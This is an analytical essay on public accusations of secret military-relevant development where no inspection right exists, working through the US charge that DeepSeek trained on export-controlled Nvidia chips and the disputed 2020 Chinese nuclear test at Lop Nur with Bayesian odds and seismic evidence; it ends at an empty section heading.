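# Public accusations of covert military-relevant AI development when no inspection exists

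## What an accusation without inspection is

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. US rules bar Blackwell shipments to China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but declined to say how the US government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to the Reuters report carried by Arab News. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and no international inspector had the right to enter the data centre and count the chips.

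A public accusation is a statement on the record, or an official briefing meant for publication, that a named actor has done something secret and either forbidden or threatening. Governments have made such accusations for decades about nuclear tests, germ weapons and missiles. Some were eventually answered through inspection, meaning that outsiders had and used a right to enter a site or examine its equipment and records. Where nobody holds that right, the accusation must rest on other material.

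Without inspection, an accuser relies on evidence it can collect from a distance. States have national technical means, which are the satellites, seismic stations and intercepts they operate themselves. Everyone else has commercial imagery, published documents, leaks and witnesses. A government that releases secret information to support its accusation makes an intelligence disclosure, which can expose its sources and methods, the people and techniques behind the information. An official who declines to explain an accusation may therefore be protecting an informant, or may have very little evidence. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the fact that these two cases look the same from outside.

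### Training runs, chips and military use

An AI model of the kind DeepSeek makes is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer runs data through the model, measures its errors and adjusts the weights repeatedly, often for months and on many chips at once. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for both training and inference, performing huge numbers of calculations in parallel. A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools them. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher interviewed for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, says OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate facility in Texas.

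Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations in it. Suppose a hypothetical run uses 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds. Its total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.6 × 10^6, or roughly 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach that total in 50 days. A training run is undisclosed if the developer has not made its existence, scale or hardware public. Companies routinely keep such details from competitors, so nondisclosure is not a mark of guilt.

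Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The stronger model may generate answers for the newer one to imitate or, in the version that Reuters described, grade the newer one's answers. The official said in February that DeepSeek had probably done this with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This charge is separate from the one about chips, because a developer can distil a model without using a banned processor, and the rule it breaks is most likely a company's terms of use.

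The official's charge, as Reuters reported it, did not concern weapons, but other people raised military concerns. Some in Washington feared that Chinese firms would divert commercial chips to the armed forces. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, argued in The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* that companies that ignore export controls would also ignore a condition against helping the Chinese military.

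The worry has a technical basis. The same chips can train a chatbot or a model that sorts drone footage, and a company can copy a finished model's files to an army's computers. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. A general-purpose commercial model is a plausible starting point for that.

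Civilian and military AI can use the same hardware, which makes it harder to infer a facility's purpose from the hardware inside. A hall of Nvidia Blackwell chips has an obvious civilian explanation, while a hall of centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade has few.

### Three ways to lack an inspector

Sometimes, as with AI training, there is no rule for an inspector to check. As of December 2026, no known treaty limits how large a model anyone may train, what hardware they may use, or whom they may train it for.

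The nearest thing to a binding text is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, or to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run for an army would probably fit all three exceptions. The convention was also not in force by September 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported one, from the European Union.

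Other diplomacy has produced less. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks concern weapons, so even a successful outcome might not have covered the training of models. In July, twenty-nine countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China describes its purpose as cooperation and governance, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

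The leaders of the two main AI powers agreed in September to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but they have not agreed on limits. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two men had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this. Limits on development itself remain an industry proposal. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to common thresholds, but he gave neither a first figure nor a date (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI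 development*).

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it still has no inspectorate. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. An accuser can cite the article it thinks a state has broken, and the accused can affirm its commitment to the same article, but there is no standing body of inspectors to check.

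A treaty may also provide for inspections that cannot take place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows on-site inspection only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 listed states. Nine ratifications are still missing, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The organisation's sensors already operate, but when the United States accused China in February 2026 of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020, its head, Robert Floyd, said that sensor data alone could not settle the cause of the tremors and that the mechanisms that might do so were not yet available. A state can create a similar situation by expelling inspectors, as North Korea did with the International Atomic Energy Agency's staff in 2009.

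Disputes over access go back to the beginning of test-ban diplomacy. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, Washington and Moscow were divided on a comprehensive ban by one number, the yearly quota of on-site inspections. They never agreed on it, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the kind hardest to identify from abroad.

These gaps leave an accuser with different options. If the accused has signed the test ban, the accuser can press for the missing ratifications. If the accusation concerns biological weapons, the accuser can invoke a prohibition that the accused has accepted. If it concerns AI, the accuser must first persuade its audience that the act was wrong.

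### What the accused may have broken

The word "violation" covers charges of very different weight, and accusers do not always say which they mean.

The gravest accusation is that a state has breached a treaty. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a test-ban signatory. In its August 2019 compliance report, the State Department had expressed only "concerns". A compliance finding is a government's formal judgement on whether another state has kept a commitment, and moving from concern to violation is a large step.

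China has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, so it has a lighter duty than a full party. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio makes the same point about governments that have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The lighter duty hardly helps a country accused of nuclear testing, since few acts defeat a test ban more directly than a test. The negotiators understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small.

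A political commitment is a promise without legal force. The United States has observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing since 1992, and China's foreign ministry responded to DiNanno by urging Washington to renew the five nuclear-weapon states' commitment to such a moratorium. Political commitments are also common in AI. Several governments and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised in a French-led declaration to share more information and build early-warning systems for serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding. A signatory that hid such an incident could be accused of bad faith but would face few other consequences under the declaration.

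The DeepSeek case falls into a third category, an alleged breach of another country's law. Export controls are national rules on which goods may go to which foreign users, and Beijing never consented to the American ones. Its embassy in Washington replied to the February charge by objecting to the "expansive use of export controls", which disputes the rule but not the facts. It is also unclear who would have broken the law. An exporter, a smuggler or a middleman in a third country might be as much to blame as DeepSeek, and the official would not say how the chips had travelled. Reuters wrote that the facts "could represent a violation", while McGuire, commenting on the same story, said China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls. The public had seen no evidence that would justify the stronger wording.

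Finally, secret development may break no rule. In December 1960 American officials and newspapers revealed that Israel was building a nuclear reactor at Dimona. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and Israel has never joined it. A hypothetical AI counterpart would be a Chinese company that trains a large model for the army, on Chinese chips, in a building it never announced. No treaty, promise or American export rule would prohibit this. A foreign government might have excellent reasons to make the project public, and it could honestly allege that the project was dangerous, but an allegation that it violated a rule would be false even if every reported fact were correct.

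### Who makes the charge

Governments are best equipped to collect intelligence and can back their accusations with penalties. Legislators can hold hearings and publish reports, sometimes after secret briefings, and need not be as cautious as the executive about upsetting a negotiation. Companies have evidence that satellites cannot collect. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both alleged distillation, hold the records of who queried their models, but they also compete with the firms they accuse.

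Exile groups may have people inside the country, and they usually want its government removed. The National Council of Resistance of Iran clearly had this motive when it announced the hidden nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002, but inspectors later confirmed that both existed.

Private analysts work from material anyone can obtain. Renny Babiarz used imagery to identify new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, China's former nuclear test site, and The New York Times published the finding in December 2023. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. DePue claimed that numerical patterns in the published weights of recent models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers matched Blackwell hardware. He wrote that this supported but did not prove the inference that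 the models were trained on Blackwells. Outsiders can check this kind of work, unlike an anonymous briefing.

The press conducts its own investigations and also reports other people's accusations. Reuters published the February story, but the American government made the accusation.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

A reader who wants to know how far to believe a charge has to combine the new evidence with how likely the thing was beforehand. Odds make the arithmetic easy. Prior odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that the charge is true for every four that it is false, a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is:

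new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 4, the new odds are 4 to 4, or even. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar companies have a secret programme and 80 do not, and that a pattern of chip purchases appears at 80% of the guilty companies and 20% of the innocent ones. The pattern then appears at 16 guilty companies and 16 innocent ones. Although it is four times as common among guilty companies, a company that shows it is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

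The conclusion depends on the starting odds as well as the evidence. Somebody who began at odds of 1 to 99 would move to 4 to 99, or about 4%. Somebody who began at even odds would move to 4 to 1, or 80%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same pattern, so arguing about the evidence alone will not make them agree.

Some facts that seem like evidence have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A huge new data centre is one, if the company would have built it for its commercial customers anyway. A denial is usually another. China's foreign ministry called the nuclear-test charge "completely groundless", which an innocent government and a guilty one could both be expected to say. A second newspaper report that quotes the same official also adds almost nothing, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given the truth or falsity of the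 charge.

Inspection is valuable because it can provide strong evidence for or against an accusation. A competent count of the chips in the Inner Mongolia data centre might multiply the odds that the claim about their location is true by a hundred, or nearly rule it out. Without that count, an accuser has to build a case from weaker pieces of evidence, each of which perhaps doubles or quadruples the odds, and has to show that they do not all come from the same informant.

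## Working out what happened from outside the site

The US accusation that China conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 is a good case for this arithmetic. Much of the physical evidence is public, but nearly all of it is weak, and some writers have drawn stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

### Two weeks in February 2026

Thomas DiNanno's speech in Geneva on 6 February contained very little that anyone could check. His *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security* (2026) alleges that China had already conducted nuclear tests and had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tonnes, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*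 (2026) from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). DiNanno's statement also alleges that China hid its work by decoupling, which weakens the seismic waves from an explosion. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but gave no hour, exact location or magnitude.

Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), responded the same day. The CTBTO says that 307 of the 337 planned facilities in its International Monitoring System are certified. They record waves in the ground and oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they filter the air for radioactive particles. Floyd said the system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed this. He also said the system could detect tests of about 500 tonnes and above. This limit matters because DiNanno had not claimed a test that large.

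Outside experts began searching public records. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign in public seismic data of an explosion near the test site, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) used recordings of 76 earlier events as templates and searched three days of data for signals of the same shape. This method can pick out events too weak for an ordinary detector, which raises an alarm when the energy in a recording jumps above the background noise. Kitov did not know the hour of the alleged test. He found 30 events in a rectangle roughly 750 kilometres on a side, and 12 of them were on 22 June, which left too many candidates for anyone looking for a secret test that day. No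 analyst had reviewed these automatic results, however, and the organisation's own reviewed bulletin listed one event. Kitov thought most of the 30 came from open-pit mining and other industry, because 20 of them fell between 06:00 and 15:00.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the missing time in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank. He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had detected a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC, or 17:18 in Beijing, and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to the transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). In a second statement that day, Floyd said his network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level and so too small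 for him to name a cause.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first reported nothing suggestive of an explosion and then reported two events. He was most likely answering different questions. On 6 February he said whether anything on the day in question looked like a nuclear test, and on 17 February he said what the instruments had recorded at a particular minute. His first statement did not mean that the ground had been still.

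Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, said it had found the 09:18 signal independently and could neither confirm nor refute that a nuclear test had taken place.

### Explosion or earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. At Makanchi the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which NORSAR said could fit an explosion, according to Liang.

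But a slipping fault sends out strong compressional waves in some directions and weak ones in others, and a single station records the waves from only one direction. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, says in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the signal was also weak and that a natural event remained possible. In 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM.

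Yeaw excluded mining, arguing that mines fire their charges in a rapid series, known as ripple fire, while this was a single explosion. That is a reasonable argument against ordinary quarry work, but it does not exclude a single conventional blast. The time does not exclude one either, because 09:18 falls within the part of the day when Kitov found most of the region's events. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal. The ratio of compressional to shear waves can help to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but it cannot show whether the explosion was nuclear.

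Seismologists do much better with larger events. On 27 February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* that its recordings resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests. The June 2020 signal had a magnitude of 2.75. Each whole step of magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the recorded waves, so the June 2020 waves were about a hundred times smaller. The ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, China's last years of acknowledged testing, measured from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so none of them is a close match for the June 2020 signal.

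### Where the signal came from

Yeaw put the explosion "right near" the test site. Floyd's published coordinates for his two events are about 59 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's estimate, well over 100 kilometres from the site. In August, the German research institute SWP placed the source beneath the test site in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026).

These positions are hard to reconcile, but they may all be less precise than they look. NORSAR said publicly that it could not determine the location precisely. A single station estimates distance from the gap between the fast compressional waves and the slower shear waves, and direction from the order in which a wave reaches its sensors. Makanchi is about 720 kilometres (450 miles) from Lop Nur, and at that range an error of five degrees in direction shifts the estimated location by about 60 kilometres. Floyd's coordinates therefore do not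 rule out the test site, though the signal is not firm evidence that the event happened there.

The two events were 12 seconds apart. SWP interprets the second as the roof falling in on a cavity left by an underground explosion, but Science notes that two small earthquakes can also occur close together in time. A collapse should happen where the explosion did, and Floyd's positions put the events 59 kilometres apart. SWP could fairly reply that the positions are too rough to rule out a collapse, but then they are also too rough to support its claim that the source lay beneath the test site. Yeaw spoke of a "singular explosion" and did not use the collapse argument.

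### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate yield with formulas fitted to explosions of known size. A commonly used one for hard rock, which comes from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotonnes)

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of the yield is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or −2.27, which gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotonnes, or about 5 tonnes of TNT. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. Yeaw told his Hudson audience that the yield was "impossible to tell", but Christopher Ford, who did DiNanno's job in the first Trump administration, quotes a figure of 10 tonnes from Yeaw in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026). That figure is based on the assumption that the device was packed tightly in hard rock.

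It would be unwise to rely on any of these numbers. The formula describes mostly far larger explosions, and the calculation extends it to a yield nearly two hundred times smaller than a kilotonne. Seismological theory gives some reason to expect that, for small explosions, magnitude rises by 1 rather than 0.75 with each tenfold increase in yield. If so, and if a one-kilotonne explosion still measures 4.45, the same signal implies a yield of 20 tonnes.

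The magnitude is uncertain too. About 80 minutes after the alleged test, a larger and plainly unrelated event shook the region. The US Geological Survey measured it at 4.1, while the test-ban organisation's bulletin lists it at 3.87. A difference of that size roughly doubles or halves the estimated yield. Many stations recorded that event, so the error is probably larger for a faint signal recorded at one station.

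### How decoupling works

When a bomb explodes in tightly packed rock, it crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, much of the energy heats and compresses the gas there. The pressure has fallen by the time it reaches the walls, so the wave that enters the rock is much weaker. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the explosion appears to be.

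The highest factor on record is 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. The same report gives 20 to 40 for hard rock. The cavity's shape matters too. Kitov notes that a sphere works best and that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved only 5 to 10. Starting from 5.4 tonnes, the true yields would be:

| Cavity | Decoupling factor | Implied yield |
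|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 5 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes |

The sources disagree about which row could apply to Lop Nur. Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, say in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site is built into a salt lake and so suits the technique. Liang says China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Liang's point seems more relevant, because the technique depends on the rock around the chamber, and a dried lake at the surface does not put a thick body of salt around a tunnel. If so, the factor of 70 is probably unattainable there. Gas from an explosion in hard rock may also seep to the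 surface through cracks, carrying radioactive debris, so Kitov thinks salt is the safer place to hide a test.

DiNanno used the phrase "hundreds of tons" about tests that China was preparing, and he gave no yield for the one in 2020, so the apparent match in the third row does not confirm his claim. Michael Gordon of The Wall Street Journal raised this distinction with Yeaw at the Hudson Institute, and Yeaw said he had nothing to add about the larger tests. The two claims were conflated almost immediately. Floyd's first statement, as Rodgers and Bermudez quote it, already refers to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes on 22 June 2020.

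SWP argues in a circle. It starts from a yield of 10 tonnes, assumes the explosion was muffled ("decoupled") and arrives at 200 to 400 tonnes. It then concludes that an explosion this big was probably nuclear, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. But the yield is that large only if the explosion was muffled, and the main reason to think so is the American charge. Without that assumption, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive at most would explain the signal.

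### How much a missing signal tells us

How strongly a lack of evidence counts against an accusation depends on how likely evidence would be if the accusation were true. Suppose a monitoring system would identify 99% of 5,000-tonne tests in hard rock. If it identifies nothing, the odds that such a test took place fall by a factor of 100. Now suppose it would identify only 5% of muffled 200-tonne tests. It would miss the other 95%, so identifying nothing hardly changes the odds.

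Floyd's 500-tonne threshold is the size at which his system can identify a probable nuclear test. The system can record much smaller events, and did so here. Under the hard-rock formula, 500 tonnes corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2. This is reasonably close to Kitov's finding that the organisation's regional catalogue becomes incomplete below roughly 4.0. A signal of 2.75 was therefore well within the range where the routine bulletin misses real events. The organisation's silence was too weak as evidence to rebut DiNanno, although some public comment treated it as a rebuttal.

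Satellite images raise the same problem. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. A fresh crater or collapsed hillside would have been strong evidence for the charge, but a small explosion in a chamber deep underground need not leave either. The tunnellers could also have finished their visible work before March or used another part of the very large site. Rodgers and Bermudez call the imagery inconclusive.

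Radioactive particles would be stronger evidence, because a chain reaction produces certain isotopes that no chemical explosive or earthquake can. Nobody has announced finding any, which counts slightly against the charge. But a well-sealed chamber might have released none, and the United States might keep a detection secret.

### Adding up the evidence

The first step is to estimate the prior odds of a nuclear test. China has reasons to test, since it conducted 45 nuclear tests before stopping in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal quickly. But very few magnitude 2.75 events are nuclear tests.

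The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Given that something shook the ground at 09:18, the question is whether it was a nuclear explosion.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the test happened | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring identified no test | 95% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Signal looks like an explosion | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Second event 12 seconds away | similar | similar | 1 |
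| No change in images of the tunnels | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| No announcement of radioactive particles | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |

The entries multiply to about 1.4, which would move someone who began at 20% to about 27% and someone who began at even odds to 59%. Another reader could change the entries and get a different answer, but it is hard to see how the public physical evidence could justify Yeaw's near-certainty.

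The American government has not said whether it learned the time of the test before or after it found the signal, and the answer could matter more than the whole table. If an intercepted message had named 09:18, and analysts then found a signal at that minute, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. With 12 events a day in Kitov's whole rectangle, the chance that one would fall within a minute of a time chosen in advance is about 1 in 60, and it is smaller for the area near Lop Nur. Kitov's method may miss some events of this size, which would raise the chance somewhat. Such a match would make it very likely that China had set something off, though it would not prove that the explosion was nuclear. If analysts instead searched the recordings for a suspicious signal and dated the test from it, the matching times would not be evidence of a test.

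Ford argues that the Americans clearly have more than seismology, and he is right about that, because no seismometer can reveal the designated yield of a test that has not happened. He finds the charge "highly credible", partly because of his years in government, and he favours small American tests in response. But secret evidence about preparations for future tests is not necessarily evidence about 22 June 2020. When a Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion was based on intelligence or on circumstantial evidence, he only repeated the time, the magnitude and the station.

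Better evidence could exist. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large seismometer network that outsiders mostly cannot use, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that its recordings could settle the matter. American agencies might hold photographs of a containment vessel, intercepted conversations among weapons scientists, or air samples collected by aircraft. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by mapping gravity and electrical resistance above the site.

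The United States is also trying to learn how to recognize a muffled explosion from a distance. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, reports that the country's nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026, with the stated aim of improving the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the charge against China. The experiment may help analysts interpret the next suspicious signal, but it cannot provide recordings from more stations for June 2020. In August, SWP, which takes the charge seriously, still called the evidence inconclusive.

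### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions without defining them. The United States interprets it as banning any supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one, and Liang says the negotiators did too. But Lewis told NPR that China and Russia might read the treaty as permitting small chain reactions, and Rodgers and Bermudez also say there is no agreed definition. At the Hudson Institute, Yeaw said that "yield-producing", the term he and DiNanno had used, covers any supercritical chain reaction, including those in hydronuclear experiments, which release very little nuclear energy.

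The American charge could therefore describe a weapon test with a yield of several hundred tonnes or a laboratory-scale experiment, which differ enormously in what China would learn and how easily anyone could detect them. The United States has also run small experiments. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, President Eisenhower approved underground safety tests near Los Alamos during a testing moratorium, after scientists found that a weapon in the stockpile might go off by accident. Some of those tests produced a nuclear yield.

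American claims about Chinese nuclear testing changed considerably before DiNanno's speech. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said China was using explosive containment chambers at its test site. The State Department's report that August said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. In June 2020 the department wrote of "concerns" about China's adherence to the American zero-yield standard, citing the chambers, heavy digging at Lop Nur and the frequent blocking of data from monitoring stations in China. Ford, who worked on that report, says officials finished drafting it before 22 June, so the alleged test cannot have influenced it. In 2026 the United States said without qualification that China had tested. The accusation expanded in March, when, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear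 Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, The Washington Post reported that American agencies believed China had held a series of very small tests in recent years.

The small capacity of the chambers suggests that these statements do not form a growing case about one activity. By Ford's account, Soviet vessels of this kind held explosions of up to 50 kilograms of TNT, a hundredth of the smallest plausible estimate from the hard-rock formula for the 2020 signal. If China was conducting experiments like those, Makanchi would almost certainly not have detected them. The earlier suspicions may therefore be correct even if the 2020 event was an earthquake, and they may be wrong even if it was an explosion.

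Nobody outside the government knows why its wording hardened. A former senior official told CNN that the information about 2020 had been declassified, which suggests that at least some of it was not new. Rodgers and Bermudez offer another possibility, that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 gave analysts a better idea of what to look for in old data.

China has denied the accusation. Its foreign ministry called it "outright lies" in a statement to the news agency AFP, and on 11 February a spokesman, Lin Jian, accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, repeated his claim. Both denials came before Yeaw published the hour of the alleged test. SWP criticises Beijing for still not having offered a convincing explanation by August. This deserves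 some weight, but not much, because China habitually withholds seismic data and military information and might do so whether or not it had tested. Chinese officials could also have done what Yeaw describes and sincerely denied an "explosive test", because the term is undefined and they may not regard a tiny chain reaction as an explosion.

### Missile silos that anyone could photograph

Five years earlier, private analysts had exposed another part of China's nuclear build-up much more easily. In June 2021 Lewis and a colleague, Decker Eveleth, announced that they had used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Gansu desert. The next month Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and a third was soon found in Inner Mongolia.

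The analysts could see the construction directly, including the domes that covered the holes, the regular spacing of about three kilometres, and the roads and trenches between them. They could also compare these features with silos that China had already built elsewhere. Some Chinese commentators suggested a wind farm, but a wind farm would soon have towers and turbines, so anybody who doubted the analysts could check by buying a later image. The evidence overwhelmingly favoured silos even before any government confirmed the finding. DiNanno complained in his Geneva speech that China still denied the evidence of these sites, but the denials had persuaded few people who had seen the images.

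A nuclear test is over in a fraction of a second, so a later image cannot capture the explosion itself. The silos stayed in place and could be photographed again, but images could not show whether a closed silo held a missile, so counting silos never established the number of weapons.

Images of Lop Nur also show three tunnels under excavation and 30-metre rigs for drilling shafts. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz told Science that two recent shafts were "most likely" for yield-producing tests. This is decent evidence for DiNanno's claim that China is preparing to test, although the American and Russian sites have had similar construction. Shafts dug in the past few years are not evidence of what happened at 09:18 on 22 June 2020.

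## Deciding between private protest, an international body and a public charge

A government that decides another state is probably cheating has to choose whom, if anyone, to tell. It can say nothing and keep watching. It can protest privately to the accused, brief its allies, or give its evidence in confidence to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Or it can make the charge in public, as DiNanno did in Geneva.

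The more widely a government shares an accusation, the more pressure and risk it creates. A private protest lets the accused stop without admitting anything, but it also warns them that somebody is watching. Allies who are told can withhold technology from the accused or add their own threats, but they can also leak the accusation. An international body can demand an explanation in its own name, which is harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. A public charge also reaches voters, companies and enemies. A government has good reason to start privately if it has time, because it can still go public if that fails but can't make a charge private once it is public.

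### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often keep quiet about violations to protect their sources and methods. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2020) call this the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Revealing a violation may bring what they call an incrimination benefit, such as sanctions on the violator or a warning to others. It may also carry an adaptation cost, because people who learn how a government watches them can change their behaviour. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders used the warning to have the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

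In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson quote CIA memos from March 1963 about the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that President Kennedy had made public. The release won him support at home and united other countries against the deployment. But the CIA complained in one memo that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and its director wrote that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. Kennedy was surely right to accept that damage, since the missiles were already in Cuba. A government that only suspects a research programme has less to gain from publishing its evidence, and may damage its intelligence collection just as much.

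The accuser faces no dilemma if the accused cannot adapt, perhaps because it lacks the money to move a plant underground, or if it already knows how the accuser collects information. Yeaw, for example, could name the seismic station at Makanchi without giving away a secret. If the Americans also had an intercepted conversation between Chinese weapons scientists, they could lose the source by publishing it. An accuser can leave out the sensitive parts, but the charge then becomes less credible because governments are known to lie sometimes about their rivals.

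Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that can keep secrets. A government shows the body its evidence, the body checks it, and the public sees only the conclusion. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such rules, including more closed hearings. American officials, who had been withholding evidence, then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

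### Evidence from nuclear inspections

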